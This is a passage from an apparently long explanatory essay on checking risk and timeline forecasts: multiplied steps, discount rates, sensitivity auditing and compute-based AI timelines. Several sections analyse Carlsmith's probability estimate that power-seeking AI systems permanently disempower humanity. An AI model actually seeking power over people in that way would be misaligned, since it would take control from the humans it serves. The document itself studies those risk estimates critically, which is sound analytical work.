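Forecasters could test whether they rely on a model by recording in advance how they would adjust its answer if it gave 2028, 2032 or 2040. A forecaster who would add a year and a half each time is relying on the model, but one who would end up near 2032 each time is relying on their own judgement, and the model could be removed without changing the forecast.

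Lifland's largest adjustment was to the chance that superintelligence would follow the AC within three years, which he raised from the 43% in his simulations to 60%. He did this mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on designing and making computer hardware and on the wider economy. The adjustment changed the conclusion from superintelligence probably taking more than three years to follow the AC to probably taking less.

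## Does splitting a question into steps decide the answer?

The probability of a catastrophe that has never happened can't be estimated by extending a trend line, so authors who want a number often split the event into steps, estimate a probability for each and multiply, as in the invented report. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humans. His argument concerns AIs that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would do for them. He calls these APS systems.

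| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
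| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the steps.

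The table lets a reader find the line they disagree with. For example, the 65% in the top row comes from a forecast of AI progress that the report does not discuss, and Carlsmith invited readers to substitute their own figure. Someone who is now certain that APS systems will be affordable by 2070, and keeps the other rows the same, gets 7.9%. That is still below Carlsmith's revised estimate, so he probably raised at least one other step too.

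The table can also hide how much small changes to the steps move the result. Raising every step by ten percentage points, and the last to 100%, gives 12.7%, while lowering every step by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could say whether their real view of such a step is 40% or 50%, and Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood. His low-end and high-end values for the premises gave a range of about 1% to 40%. So no single premise among the six drives the 5%, which depends mostly on how pessimistic the author is across all of them.

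### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, thinks splitting an event into steps tends to make it look too unlikely. He calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver put the chance at 2%, close to the 1.6% that six stages at 50% each give, and Trump won the nomination.

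Yudkowsky's main explanation, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that forecasters forget to assume that the earlier stages have already happened. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates, rather than a Trump who had already got through the earlier stages.

For example, suppose AI developers are equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful ones have a 20% chance of missing a danger and a 20% chance of failing to stop the system in time. For careless ones, both chances are 80%. Before anyone knows which kind a developer is, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But a developer who misses a danger has an 80% chance of being careless, and so a 68% chance of also failing to stop the system. The correct chance of both failures is therefore 50% × 68% = 34%.

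People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, so each extra step lowers the product. If a cautious forecaster gives 99% to each of ten practically certain steps, the result falls by about a tenth. The event may also be possible without some of the listed steps.

Carlsmith had discussed all three problems in his report. He agreed that his premises aren't strictly necessary, since someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, and that 5% is therefore a lower bound even for this kind of catastrophe. He tried to condition on earlier steps, and wrote that assuming the second and third premises makes the fourth much more likely. His main defence was that an argument with few premises, or a direct guess, has the same kind of flaw, because it can hide how many things have to happen, and some events do need many things to happen.

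### What the reviewers' numbers show

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of the report, and Carlsmith published most of them, with the reviewers' probabilities, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The philosopher David Thorstad gave an overall probability of 0.00002%, which is equivalent to an average of about 8% on each of six steps. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that number was much too low.

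Two reviewers doubted the probabilities they got by multiplying their answers. Ben Garfinkel's came to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have biased his estimate downwards even if the argument needs them all. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, said his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his six answers, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

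The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and asked whether the product of their answers differed from their direct estimate. Their median for the whole argument was 1%, but their medians for the last three steps were 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.5% even if the first three steps are certain. The two figures can differ because the middle forecaster on one step need not be the middle forecaster on another. A reader who multiplies published medians may therefore get a number that nobody in the group believes.

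### Putting ranges on the steps

Carlsmith gave one probability for each step. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 contest on AI forecasts, argued that uncertainty about the steps makes a low risk much more likely than the usual estimates imply. Bates took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that other civilisations seem bound to exist, yet nobody has seen any.

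"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star, and each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. If a simulation instead draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100, but a few simulated galaxies have very large numbers of civilisations and many have almost none.

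Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with published estimates of the real factors, picking one at random for each factor and multiplying them. The mean was 53 million civilisations, the median was 100, and there was a 30% chance of fewer than one.

Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. The survey's six steps resembled Carlsmith's, but they assumed that human-level AI would be invented, had no 2070 deadline and excluded deliberate misuse. A simulation picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers together. It repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Bates gave 1.6% as the headline figure. The contest's sponsor had put the risk at around 15%.

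Bates got the 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds from all the runs and converting the result back into a probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.

### Three steps and five summaries

Suppose a disaster needs three steps, and each has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely. If the three probabilities are independent, the risk can be 0.1%, 0.9%, 8.1% or 72.9%. If one underlying fact, such as how hard AI is to control, makes all three probabilities the same, the risk is either 0.1% or 72.9%.

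| Summary of the risk | Steps independent | Steps move together |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| Geometric mean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Chance that the risk is below 3% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the risk is above 50% | 12.5% | 50% |

All of these figures come from the same beliefs about each step, so an author could truthfully report a risk of 2.7%, a risk of 36.5%, or an even chance of living in a low-risk world.

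The mean is the right estimate of the probability that the disaster will happen. Among 1,000 worlds with independent steps, 125 have a probability of 0.9 for all three steps, and the disaster happens in about 91 of those. It also happens in about 34 of the other 875, for a total of 125, or 12.5%. The geometric mean gives only 27, so an insurer who used it to set premiums would go bankrupt.

This is also why the method does less for AI risk than for the Fermi paradox. The probability that the galaxy is empty depends on the whole spread of possible numbers of civilizations, so an average of 100 is a poor guide to it. The probability of a single catastrophe depends only on the mean. When the steps are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so adding ranges around the same averages doesn't change the overall probability. A commenter on Bates's essay correctly predicted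 this result for the survey. Multiplying the averages for the six steps gives 9.74%, and the mean of the 5,000 runs was 9.65%.

Together, the essay and Bates's replies to comments give six estimates from the same 42 people.

| How the answers are combined | Risk |
|---|---|
| Ask for the overall risk directly, then take the geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Take the geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
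| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the mean | 17.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds divides the result by six or more. Combining different people's answers to different steps, which treats the steps as independent, cuts the mean almost in half, because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. Bates called this the strongest objection to the method, but thought an error of that size was tolerable when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more. Whether to mix the answers this way depends on why they are correlated. Mixing removes a bias if some people are pessimistic by temperament,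 but it removes a real dependence between the steps if they share a common cause.

The 1.6% also depended on low answers from ten of the 42 people, each of whom had given at least one answer below 10%. When Bates followed another commenter's suggestion to drop the most extreme answers, leaving out the highest and lowest 10% for each step, the headline figure rose to about 7%.

Bates's main point was that funders should look at the whole distribution, though the essay also defended the geometric mean of odds as a reasonable default. The geometric mean of odds has done well in large tests of pooling different people's forecasts of the same event, but averaging over possible worlds is a different task. The distribution matters when people can find out which world they are in before they act. Bates's example was a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire because a bad electrician may have wired it.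 The true risk is either 1% or 50%, so the owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell. In the survey, the step that best separated safe worlds from dangerous ones was whether AI systems that seek power could go on to disempower humanity. Bates therefore recommended more research on that step, much as a modeller would use a sensitivity score to find the most influential input.

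### Tests a reader can run

The quickest check is to merge some of the steps and see whether the estimate changes. Carlsmith's appendix has a three-step version with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The last step replaces three steps in the longer version that multiply to 25%. If the extra steps had been lowering his estimate, merging them should have raised it, but it fell slightly. Carlsmith doubted that this proved much because he was used to thinking in six steps. The test would be stronger with people who had never seen the longer list.

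A person can also estimate the conclusion directly, before looking at the steps, and compare that estimate with the product of the steps. In the survey, the direct estimate was higher, at 23.2% against 18.7%. Among the 14 people who described themselves as at least marginally expert, it was 39.1% against 29.6%. Both gaps are far smaller than Garfinkel's and far smaller than the differences between reviewers. A gap shows that a person's numbers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. The direct estimate may be too high because the person has a single vivid route to disaster in mind.

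The hardest test is to argue for the opposite conclusion in the same number of steps, by listing things that must all go right. For example, developers have to learn how to make AI safe, every leading company has to use the method, and governments have to stop the companies that don't. Six such requirements at 80% each leave a 26% chance of safety and a 74% chance of disaster. Carlsmith's appendix lists six reasons why things might be fine, with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, and any one of them would be enough. This isn't a real test, because each figure is 100% minus the original and the result therefore has to be a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. One of Carlsmith's reviewers similarly objected that the report examines how a catastrophe might come about, when it could have examined how humanity might reach a state in which one is very unlikely.

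The problem remains when an analysis counts the ways to survive. Grossi (2025, *What are the odds?*) discusses a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that treats humanity's protections as layers, with disaster only if every layer fails. If there were four independent layers, each with an even chance of failing, the risk would be about 6%. Grossi argues that someone with no evidence either way should estimate a higher risk than first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another.

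Both lists use moderate, reasonable-sounding probabilities, so the reader has to ask of each step whether the outcome could still happen without it. For example, deleting Carlsmith's third premise would raise his product from 5% to 13%. But his estimates for the later premises assume that the third is true, so a reader who deletes it has to lower those too, and the final figure would be below 13%.

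## Does the result depend on a value judgement?

The earlier steps in Carlsmith's argument are predictions, but the last step is partly a value judgement: that AI systems taking power from humans would drastically lower the value of humanity's future. His 95% for that step barely affects the product, and a reader who disagrees can easily change it. In other reports, a value judgement inside a formula determines most of the result.

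The best-known case is the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, a report of about 700 pages that the British government commissioned and published in October 2006. The economist Nicholas Stern and his team concluded that doing nothing about climate change would be equivalent to losing at least 5% of global GDP every year, now and forever, and perhaps 20% or more. They estimated that avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1% of GDP a year. They recommended large cuts in emissions almost at once, whereas most economists who had modelled the problem recommended small cuts at first and larger ones later.

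### The discount rate

Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage that mostly happens a century or more from now. The comparison therefore depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. Economists often calculate it with the Ramsey equation:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is how much less people's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, just because it comes later. The parameter η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

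The value of a dollar t years from now is multiplied by e^(−δt) because of the delay and by e^(−ηgt) because people will be richer by then. Together these give e^(−rt), where r = δ + ηg. Of δ, η and g, only the growth rate g is a forecast. Stern's team treated δ and η as ethical choices, while many of their critics wanted to infer them from how people save and invest.

The team used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman guessed that most economists would accept values of about δ = 2%, η = 2 and g = 2%, which give 6%. The table shows what $1,000 of future damage is worth today at each rate.

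| Years until the damage | At 1.4% | At 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $869 | $549 |
| 50 | $497 | $50 |
| 100 | $247 | $2.48 |
| 200 | $61 | less than 1 cent |

Damage a century away keeps about 25% of its value at the lower discount rate and about 0.25% at the higher one. Weitzman (2007) pointed out in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* that this has the same effect as a hundredfold disagreement about how bad the damage will be.

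### How far the choice moves the result

Weitzman reduced the Review's case to a single trade, in which the world spends 1% of GDP now to prevent a loss of 5% of GDP in 100 years. The economy grows in the meantime, so the benefit for each dollar spent is 5·e^(100(g − r)). This is $4.52 with Stern's values and 9 cents with Weitzman's.

Since r − g equals δ + (η − 1)g, growth has no effect on this trade when η is 1. The spending is then worthwhile for any δ below about 1.6%. The next table keeps growth at Stern's 1.3% and varies the two value judgements, δ and η.

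| δ | η | Discount rate | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | $4.52 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 2.8% | $1.12 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2.7% | $1.23 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 4.1% | $0.30 |

Raising either number alone leaves the spending worthwhile, but raising both makes it a bad investment. An analyst who varied one input at a time would have reported that the conclusion was robust.

William Nordhaus tested the same judgements in his own climate-economics model, DICE. With his usual values, the best carbon price for 2015 was about $35 per ton of carbon. With Stern's values for δ and η, it was about $360. When Nordhaus kept Stern's near-zero δ but raised η to about 3, so that the model matched the returns investors actually earn, the price fell to about $36. Someone can therefore agree with Stern that every generation's welfare counts equally and still recommend gradual cuts. The high price came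 from combining a low δ with a low η, although much of the argument at the time was about δ alone.

### Was the value judgement wrong?

In the Review's technical annex on ethics and discounting, Stern's team argued that people's welfare should not count for less just because they are born later, and that the only good reason to discount it is that they may never exist. A δ of 0.1% a year accounts for the risk of human extinction, and implies about a 9.5% chance of it within 100 years. The team took η = 1 from the Treasury's standard guidance on public spending.

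Weitzman objected that economists should not substitute their own preferences for those that people reveal by their behaviour. Under simple assumptions, a family that shared Stern's values would save a fraction (r − δ)/(ηr) of its permanent income, or 93% if the interest rate were 1.4%. No family saves that much. Permanent income includes the value of all future earnings, so this figure is less extreme than an ordinary savings rate of 93% would be, but it still suggests that most people care more about the present than Stern's values allow.

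That doesn't mean Stern should have copied market interest rates. People who have not been born can't buy or sell anything today, so those rates don't reflect their preferences. *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* discusses this kind of limit on market rates as a moral guide, as well as the danger of relying on rates chosen by "elites or philosopher kings". In *Sensitivity analysis*, the economist John Quiggin (2006) defended Stern against the charge of using a strange new method by pointing to a large literature on fairness between generations, including a paper by the Australian Treasury. Mityakov and Rühl (2009) argued that a near-zero δ discriminates against people alive now.

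A reader can check whether the team applied its values consistently, even though data can't settle what people owe to future generations. η also determines how much weight to give to poor people alive at the same time as rich ones, and how much to pay to avoid risk. Weitzman noticed that the team stressed the harm to the world's poor, which suggests a high η, while using a low one to ask the present generation to pay for descendants who might be ten times richer. The Review supports his point, since part of the rise from 5% to 20% comes from giving more weight to losses in poor regions. This objection is stronger than the complaint about δ because it does not require Stern to adopt anyone else's ethics. A higher η would weaken the case for action in one respect, but it would also give more weight to poor victims and to the worst outcomes.

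### Weitzman's other reason for acting

Weitzman thought the Review might turn out to be right for the wrong reasons. One of his own reasons was uncertainty about the discount rate. If 1.4% and 6% are equally likely to be correct, the analyst should average the value of a dollar a century from now at each rate, 25 cents and a quarter of a cent, rather than average the rates to get 3.7%. The average value is about 12.5 cents, which corresponds to a rate of about 2%. Averaging the rates is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the two values, which understates the average much as it did for Bates's probabilities. But the calculation treats an ethical disagreement as uncertainty about a fact, and someone who is sure of their ethics need not accept it.

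Weitzman gave a similar answer to a technical question about which market rate to use. Safe investments had returned about 1% a year and shares about 7%. Economists usually discount a project at the higher rate if it pays off most when the economy does well. Climate models assumed that damage is proportional to output, which implies the higher rate, but much of the harm would fall on farming, coasts and nature, which may not follow the rest of the economy. Weitzman calculated that if the payoff is about half tied to the economy, the right rate over a century is 1.7%, close to the rate Stern used.

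Weitzman's main reason was the risk of catastrophe. From the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, he estimated a roughly 3% chance that the world would warm by more than 6°C within a century. Nobody has experience of such a change, so the probability is itself a guess. In the standard model, if economists know the average and spread of future growth exactly, extreme outcomes are so rare that they hardly matter. Weitzman showed that if they have to estimate both from limited data, extreme outcomes become more likely, and the expected value of one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption becomes infinite, because the small chance of ruin outweighs everything else.

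No government can budget with an infinite number, but the result suggests treating emissions cuts as insurance rather than as an investment with an average return. Weitzman still favoured a different policy from Stern's: a substantial carbon tax, cuts that start modestly and grow, research into early warning signs, and emergency plans, with the option of much larger cuts in ten or twenty years.

Weitzman also suspected that fear of such disasters was the real source of the Review's urgency, and that the low discount rate let a conventional model express it. This is a guess about motives, but the team's own account partly agrees with it. In *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), members of the team wrote that they had built their case first on separate studies of temperature, water, sea level and extreme weather, and not mainly on the model that added everything up, which they called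 "grossly simplistic". If so, a removal test that deleted the model would leave the team's recommendation in place but remove the 5% to 20% figure that became the Review's headline.

### Could readers see that it was decisive?

Weitzman also criticized the Review for giving the impression that standard economics robustly supported its conclusions. He thought the team should have been more open about how much those conclusions depended on unusual discount rates. A reader could accept Stern's ethics and still think this was a fault.

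The team disclosed its approach in the annex, which gives the formula and the reasons for a low δ. It also warned in Chapter 2 that climate change would seem a much smaller problem to someone who put little value on the distant future, and mentioned in the summary that the modelling requires ethical judgements about how to treat future generations. An attentive reader could have learned that discounting mattered, but not how much.

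The headline range made this harder to see. The low figure, 5%, covers effects on the market economy and some risk of catastrophe. Counting harm to health and the environment raises it to 11%, allowing for a more sensitive climate raises it to 14%, and giving more weight to poor regions raises it to about 20%. The team used the same δ and η throughout, including in the thousand or so model runs that varied the climate and the damage. The range therefore didn't show how the result changed with the two inputs that the critics thought most important, though most readers would take it as a measure of how uncertain the answer was.

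Soon after publication, the team added a postscript with a sensitivity analysis, in which raising δ to 1.5% cut the estimated loss by roughly two-thirds. In a lecture published in 2008, Stern reported that with δ at 0.1%, raising η from 1 to 2 cut the average loss from 10.4% of consumption to 3.3%. When he assumed that damage rises much more steeply with temperature, the same change cut the loss only from 33.3% to 29.1%. The discount rate matters less in that case because warming can leave future people poorer than people are now, so their losses can no longer be discounted on the grounds that they will be rich. The effect of the value judgement therefore depends on a factual question, how bad extreme warming would be.

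Weitzman called the postscript halfhearted and thought its results showed nearly the opposite of robustness. Dietz, Anderson and colleagues (2007) replied in *Right for the Right Reasons* that action would still cost much less than inaction, and that the critics had failed to take risk and ethics seriously at the same time and had given disproportionate attention to a small part of the Review. Both sides could point to the same numbers. A loss of 3.3% is still more than the 1% cost of action, although action would not prevent all of it, but the headline of 5% to 20% does not hold when η changes.

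*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) summarises the argument of *Sensitivity analysis didn't help* (Saltelli and D'Hombres, 2010), which was aimed at Stern's critics as well as his team. According to the summary, neither side had varied all the uncertain inputs together in a properly designed analysis. Both had taken very uncertain numbers such as discount rates at face value and extended a cost-benefit calculation over two centuries, so both seemed to be using models to support positions they already held. The criticism of the method is sound, as the four-row table shows. The suggestion about motives is harder to establish, since a sincere economist with firm views on ethics would have produced the same calculation.

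### Sensitivity auditing

Saltelli and D'Hombres's complaint became one of the examples for *sensitivity auditing*, a list of seven rules for checking models used in policy arguments. The rules extend sensitivity analysis to how modellers framed the question, their unstated assumptions, and how people used the result. The left column gives each rule as worded in *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023), and the right column applies it to the Stern Review.

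| Rule | What it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics | A large model lent the result authority, but Weitzman could not trace the recommendations back to it |
| Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude | The low η, and the built-in assumption that damage is proportional to output |
| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Many runs with varied climate inputs, but one fixed value each for δ and η |
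| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | The team published a test of δ and η only after the Review had come out |
| Aim for transparency | The annex explained the discounting, but nobody reading the headline would learn of it |
| Do the right sums, not just the sums right | A focus on average losses, when the better question may have been how much insurance to buy |
| Perform thorough, state-of-the-art uncertainty and sensitivity analyses | Changing δ and η together can reverse a result that survives changing either one |

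The third rule applies "garbage in, garbage out" specifically to modellers who understate the uncertainty of their inputs to make the output look precise, or who exaggerate it to block a decision. The fourth rule would have been the easiest to follow. A table of results for two values of δ and two of η, printed beside the headline result, would have answered the charge of concealment in advance.

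The seventh rule suits value judgements less well than facts. Saltelli and colleagues want analysts to vary everything in a single analysis, including the choice of scenario. That requires a range for δ, and choosing a range for an ethical parameter means deciding how seriously to take each ethical view. A separate result for each view is more useful to readers who already know their own. The same applies to an AI risk report that compares the cost of a safety measure with a 1% chance of human extinction. The answer could differ enormously depending on whether the analysis counts only people alive today or future generations too, and an average of the two results would be of little use to someone who holds either view.

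*Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) reports that the European academies' science advice body and the European Commission's guidelines for impact assessment both recommend sensitivity auditing. It applies the rules of sensitivity auditing to six cases, including school rankings, nutrition policy and the ecological footprint. The clearest finding is about global models that estimate how much water farmers need for irrigation. These models have dozens of inputs and require large computers, but a simple equation with one input, the area of irrigated land, gives a good approximation of their results.

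Saltelli and colleagues describe a case in which outsiders and modellers worked together. A Dutch government institute had estimated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of about 110 in the country. Researchers listed 35 assumptions behind the figure, and a workshop that included the institute's own experts ranked them by their likely influence. The top-ranked assumption, which the government had asked the institute to make, was that the fields around power lines cause leukaemia at all. The most influential assumptions also tended to have the weakest support. The most troublesome were already built into the figures that the institute had taken from other studies, so an analysis of the institute's own calculation would have missed them.

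These examples show that the rules can help people find real problems, but they are weak evidence that the method works better than ordinary criticism. Its developers and their collaborators did much of the work and chose the cases. Their papers don't compare audited reports with unaudited ones, or test whether two teams auditing the same model would find the same faults. The Stern case isn't independent evidence either, because the rules came after the debate. Weitzman, Nordhaus and others had already found the problem without them. It helped that Nordhaus had had nearly the same argument with another economist, William Cline, more than a decade earlier.

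An audit can also turn into an accusation. In *whether environmental modellers are wrong*, a blogger on climate modelling objects to authors who see political motives behind incomplete uncertainty estimates. Modellers may lack time, computing power or statistical training, and the blogger thinks they are more likely to do better if critics explain what a fuller analysis would teach them. Lo Piano and colleagues expect opponents in a dispute to use the rules against each other's models, and see an advantage in this because each side then has to engage with the other's evidence.

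Even a fair audit doesn't settle how to respond to the uncertainty it finds. Saltelli and D'Hombres thought the uncertainty was too great for a two-century cost-benefit analysis to be credible, and an opponent of climate policy could cite that as a reason to wait. Weitzman thought the best reason to pay for protection against the worst outcomes was that we don't know how bad they might be.

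## What do a forecast's later revisions show about what it rested on?

Stern's team published its headline range once and then defended it. When forecasters publish new dates every few months, readers can also look for the driving considerations by comparing the cause of each change with the reasons the forecasters first gave.

A forecast may be revised because of new data, a corrected error, a new form of model or a changed judgement. Suppose the risk estimate in the invented report rises from 12% to 20%. If it rose because a study put the third probability at 0.67 instead of 0.4, the estimate rested on that number, and the forty pages supporting the 0.6 had nothing to do with the change. If the forecasters raised it after a long conversation and then adjusted the three numbers to fit, they were relying on an overall impression. The absence of a revision is also informative. When forecasters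 replace their main evidence and the forecast date hardly moves, either the new evidence agrees with the old or the date depends on something else.

### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, shared a draft report of more than 200 pages forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much.

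Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six guesses, called biological anchors, at how much computing it would take to train a comparable AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the typical size of each guess and the weight Cotra gave it. The last two columns show when effective compute would reach each anchor if it started from GPT-3's 10^23 calculations in 2020 and grew at a constant rate.

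| Anchor | Calculations | Weight | At 2.5-fold growth a year | At 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 2033 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 2043 | 2029 |
| Network with one parameter per byte of the genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2046 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2049 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2056 | 2034 |
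| All nervous systems in evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2066 | 2037 |

The other 10% covers the possibility that all six guesses are too low. "Horizon" here means roughly how much experience an AI needs, from seconds to decades, before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. This is different from METR's measure.

The 2.5 comes from Cotra's long-run assumptions that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years. Together, these mean effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 a year. The table leaves out the faster growth Cotra expected before 2025 and the limits she put on each trend. Her full calculation gave a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

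*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argues that the anchors provide no information about the date, because brains and AI systems use computing too differently for one to predict the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky argued that forecasting the date would require a graph of how much computing AI needs as knowledge improves, which nobody has. He also noted that 2050 was exactly 30 years away, and that an old half-joking rule says every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away. If the rule is right, Cotra's sense of a reasonable date may have guided her choice of inputs.

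Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that Cotra had not assumed AI would be built this way. He argued that by the time a brute-force route is affordable, somebody will probably have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one, so the date is a soft upper limit. Cotra, however, had described her result as a rough central estimate, because she expected obstacles that the model left out to cancel its bias towards late dates. Karnofsky added that his own median was 40 years away and that others who had studied the same analysis had medians of 15 years or less, so the method didn't force people towards 30. This is a fair answer to the suspicion about 30 years, but it also means that the report did not determine what its readers believed.

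### Which input was wrong

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. The most important reason was that she now thought an AI able to automate AI research would be enough, because it could quickly build the rest. She also thought such an AI might not need training on long tasks. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, later quoted her as describing the changes as "updates made from thinking about things more" and from talking to people, rather than from events.

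In February 2026, Alexander, who had helped write *AI 2027*, reviewed Cotra's Bio Anchors report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing. Her large error was in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she had forecast. She had written that she spent the least time on this input, and she had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, where progress was slower than at the frontier of AI.

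Under the table's method with the medium-horizon anchor, changing only algorithmic growth to threefold a year moves the date from 2049 to 2035. Correcting everything else moves it to 2031. The image-recognition study had found that the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, but Cotra assumed two to three years because she expected progress on transformative AI to be harder. Using 16 months gives 2043, so about six years of the 14-year shift came from her adjustment and eight from the study itself.

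Cotra's date moved in the right direction in 2022 because she changed a definition. Neither of her main reasons for revising it concerned the input that contributed most to the error.

Alexander also tested the effect of removing anchors. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the median, because the high and low anchors cancel out. That supports Yudkowsky's view that much of the report's biology did not affect its conclusion, although the cancelling is partly luck. Keeping only the short-horizon anchor would have given 2043. At the growth rate measured since the report, the forecasts based on the three brain-sized networks are only five years apart, so the choice between them matters much less than it seemed to in 2020. Nobody can yet say whether any of the anchors was right, since only the growth rates have been measured.

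Cotra had let readers change her model's inputs, and a critic writing as nostalgebraist had pointed out how much the forecast depended on one or two of them. But the model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as those many forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research attributed this overconfidence to her use of single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic progress.

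One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had determined the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had got algorithms right, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that she had little room to do so, because hers was the only suitable study at the time. The commenter answered that Cotra had found several other ways to shorten the date in her 2022 revision. That shows that the model could have produced a different answer, but not that she chose its inputs to please anyone. She also made the revision before the release of ChatGPT, when expecting AI soon became much more common.

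### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 that kept Cotra's way of estimating the computing required and added the help AI gives to AI research. With his preferred inputs, AI could do all the economy's work by about 2040. In 2025 John Crox put newer figures into the model and got an average of about 2030 across several scenarios, a shift caused by two changes.

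| Inputs changed | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Growth in effective compute, from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year | late 2034 |
| Share of AI research that 2024 systems could automate, set at 2.5% | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The growth rates are measurements, but the 2.5% was a guess that Crox admitted was hard to base on data. The guess had the larger effect because it cut the computing required for full automation about 5,000-fold, so new data explains only part of the forecast's ten-year shift. Changing each input separately also produces shifts that add up to a year or two more than the shift from changing both together, so how much of the change each input explains depends on which one a reader changes first.

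### Three revisions by the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has given reasons for each of its recent changes. The table sorts these changes by cause. The project gave amounts only for its December reasons.

| | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Model's date for a superhuman coder | Authors' medians for the Automated Coder (AC) | Authors' medians for the AC |
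| Shift | About 5 years later | About 1.5 years earlier | About half a year earlier |
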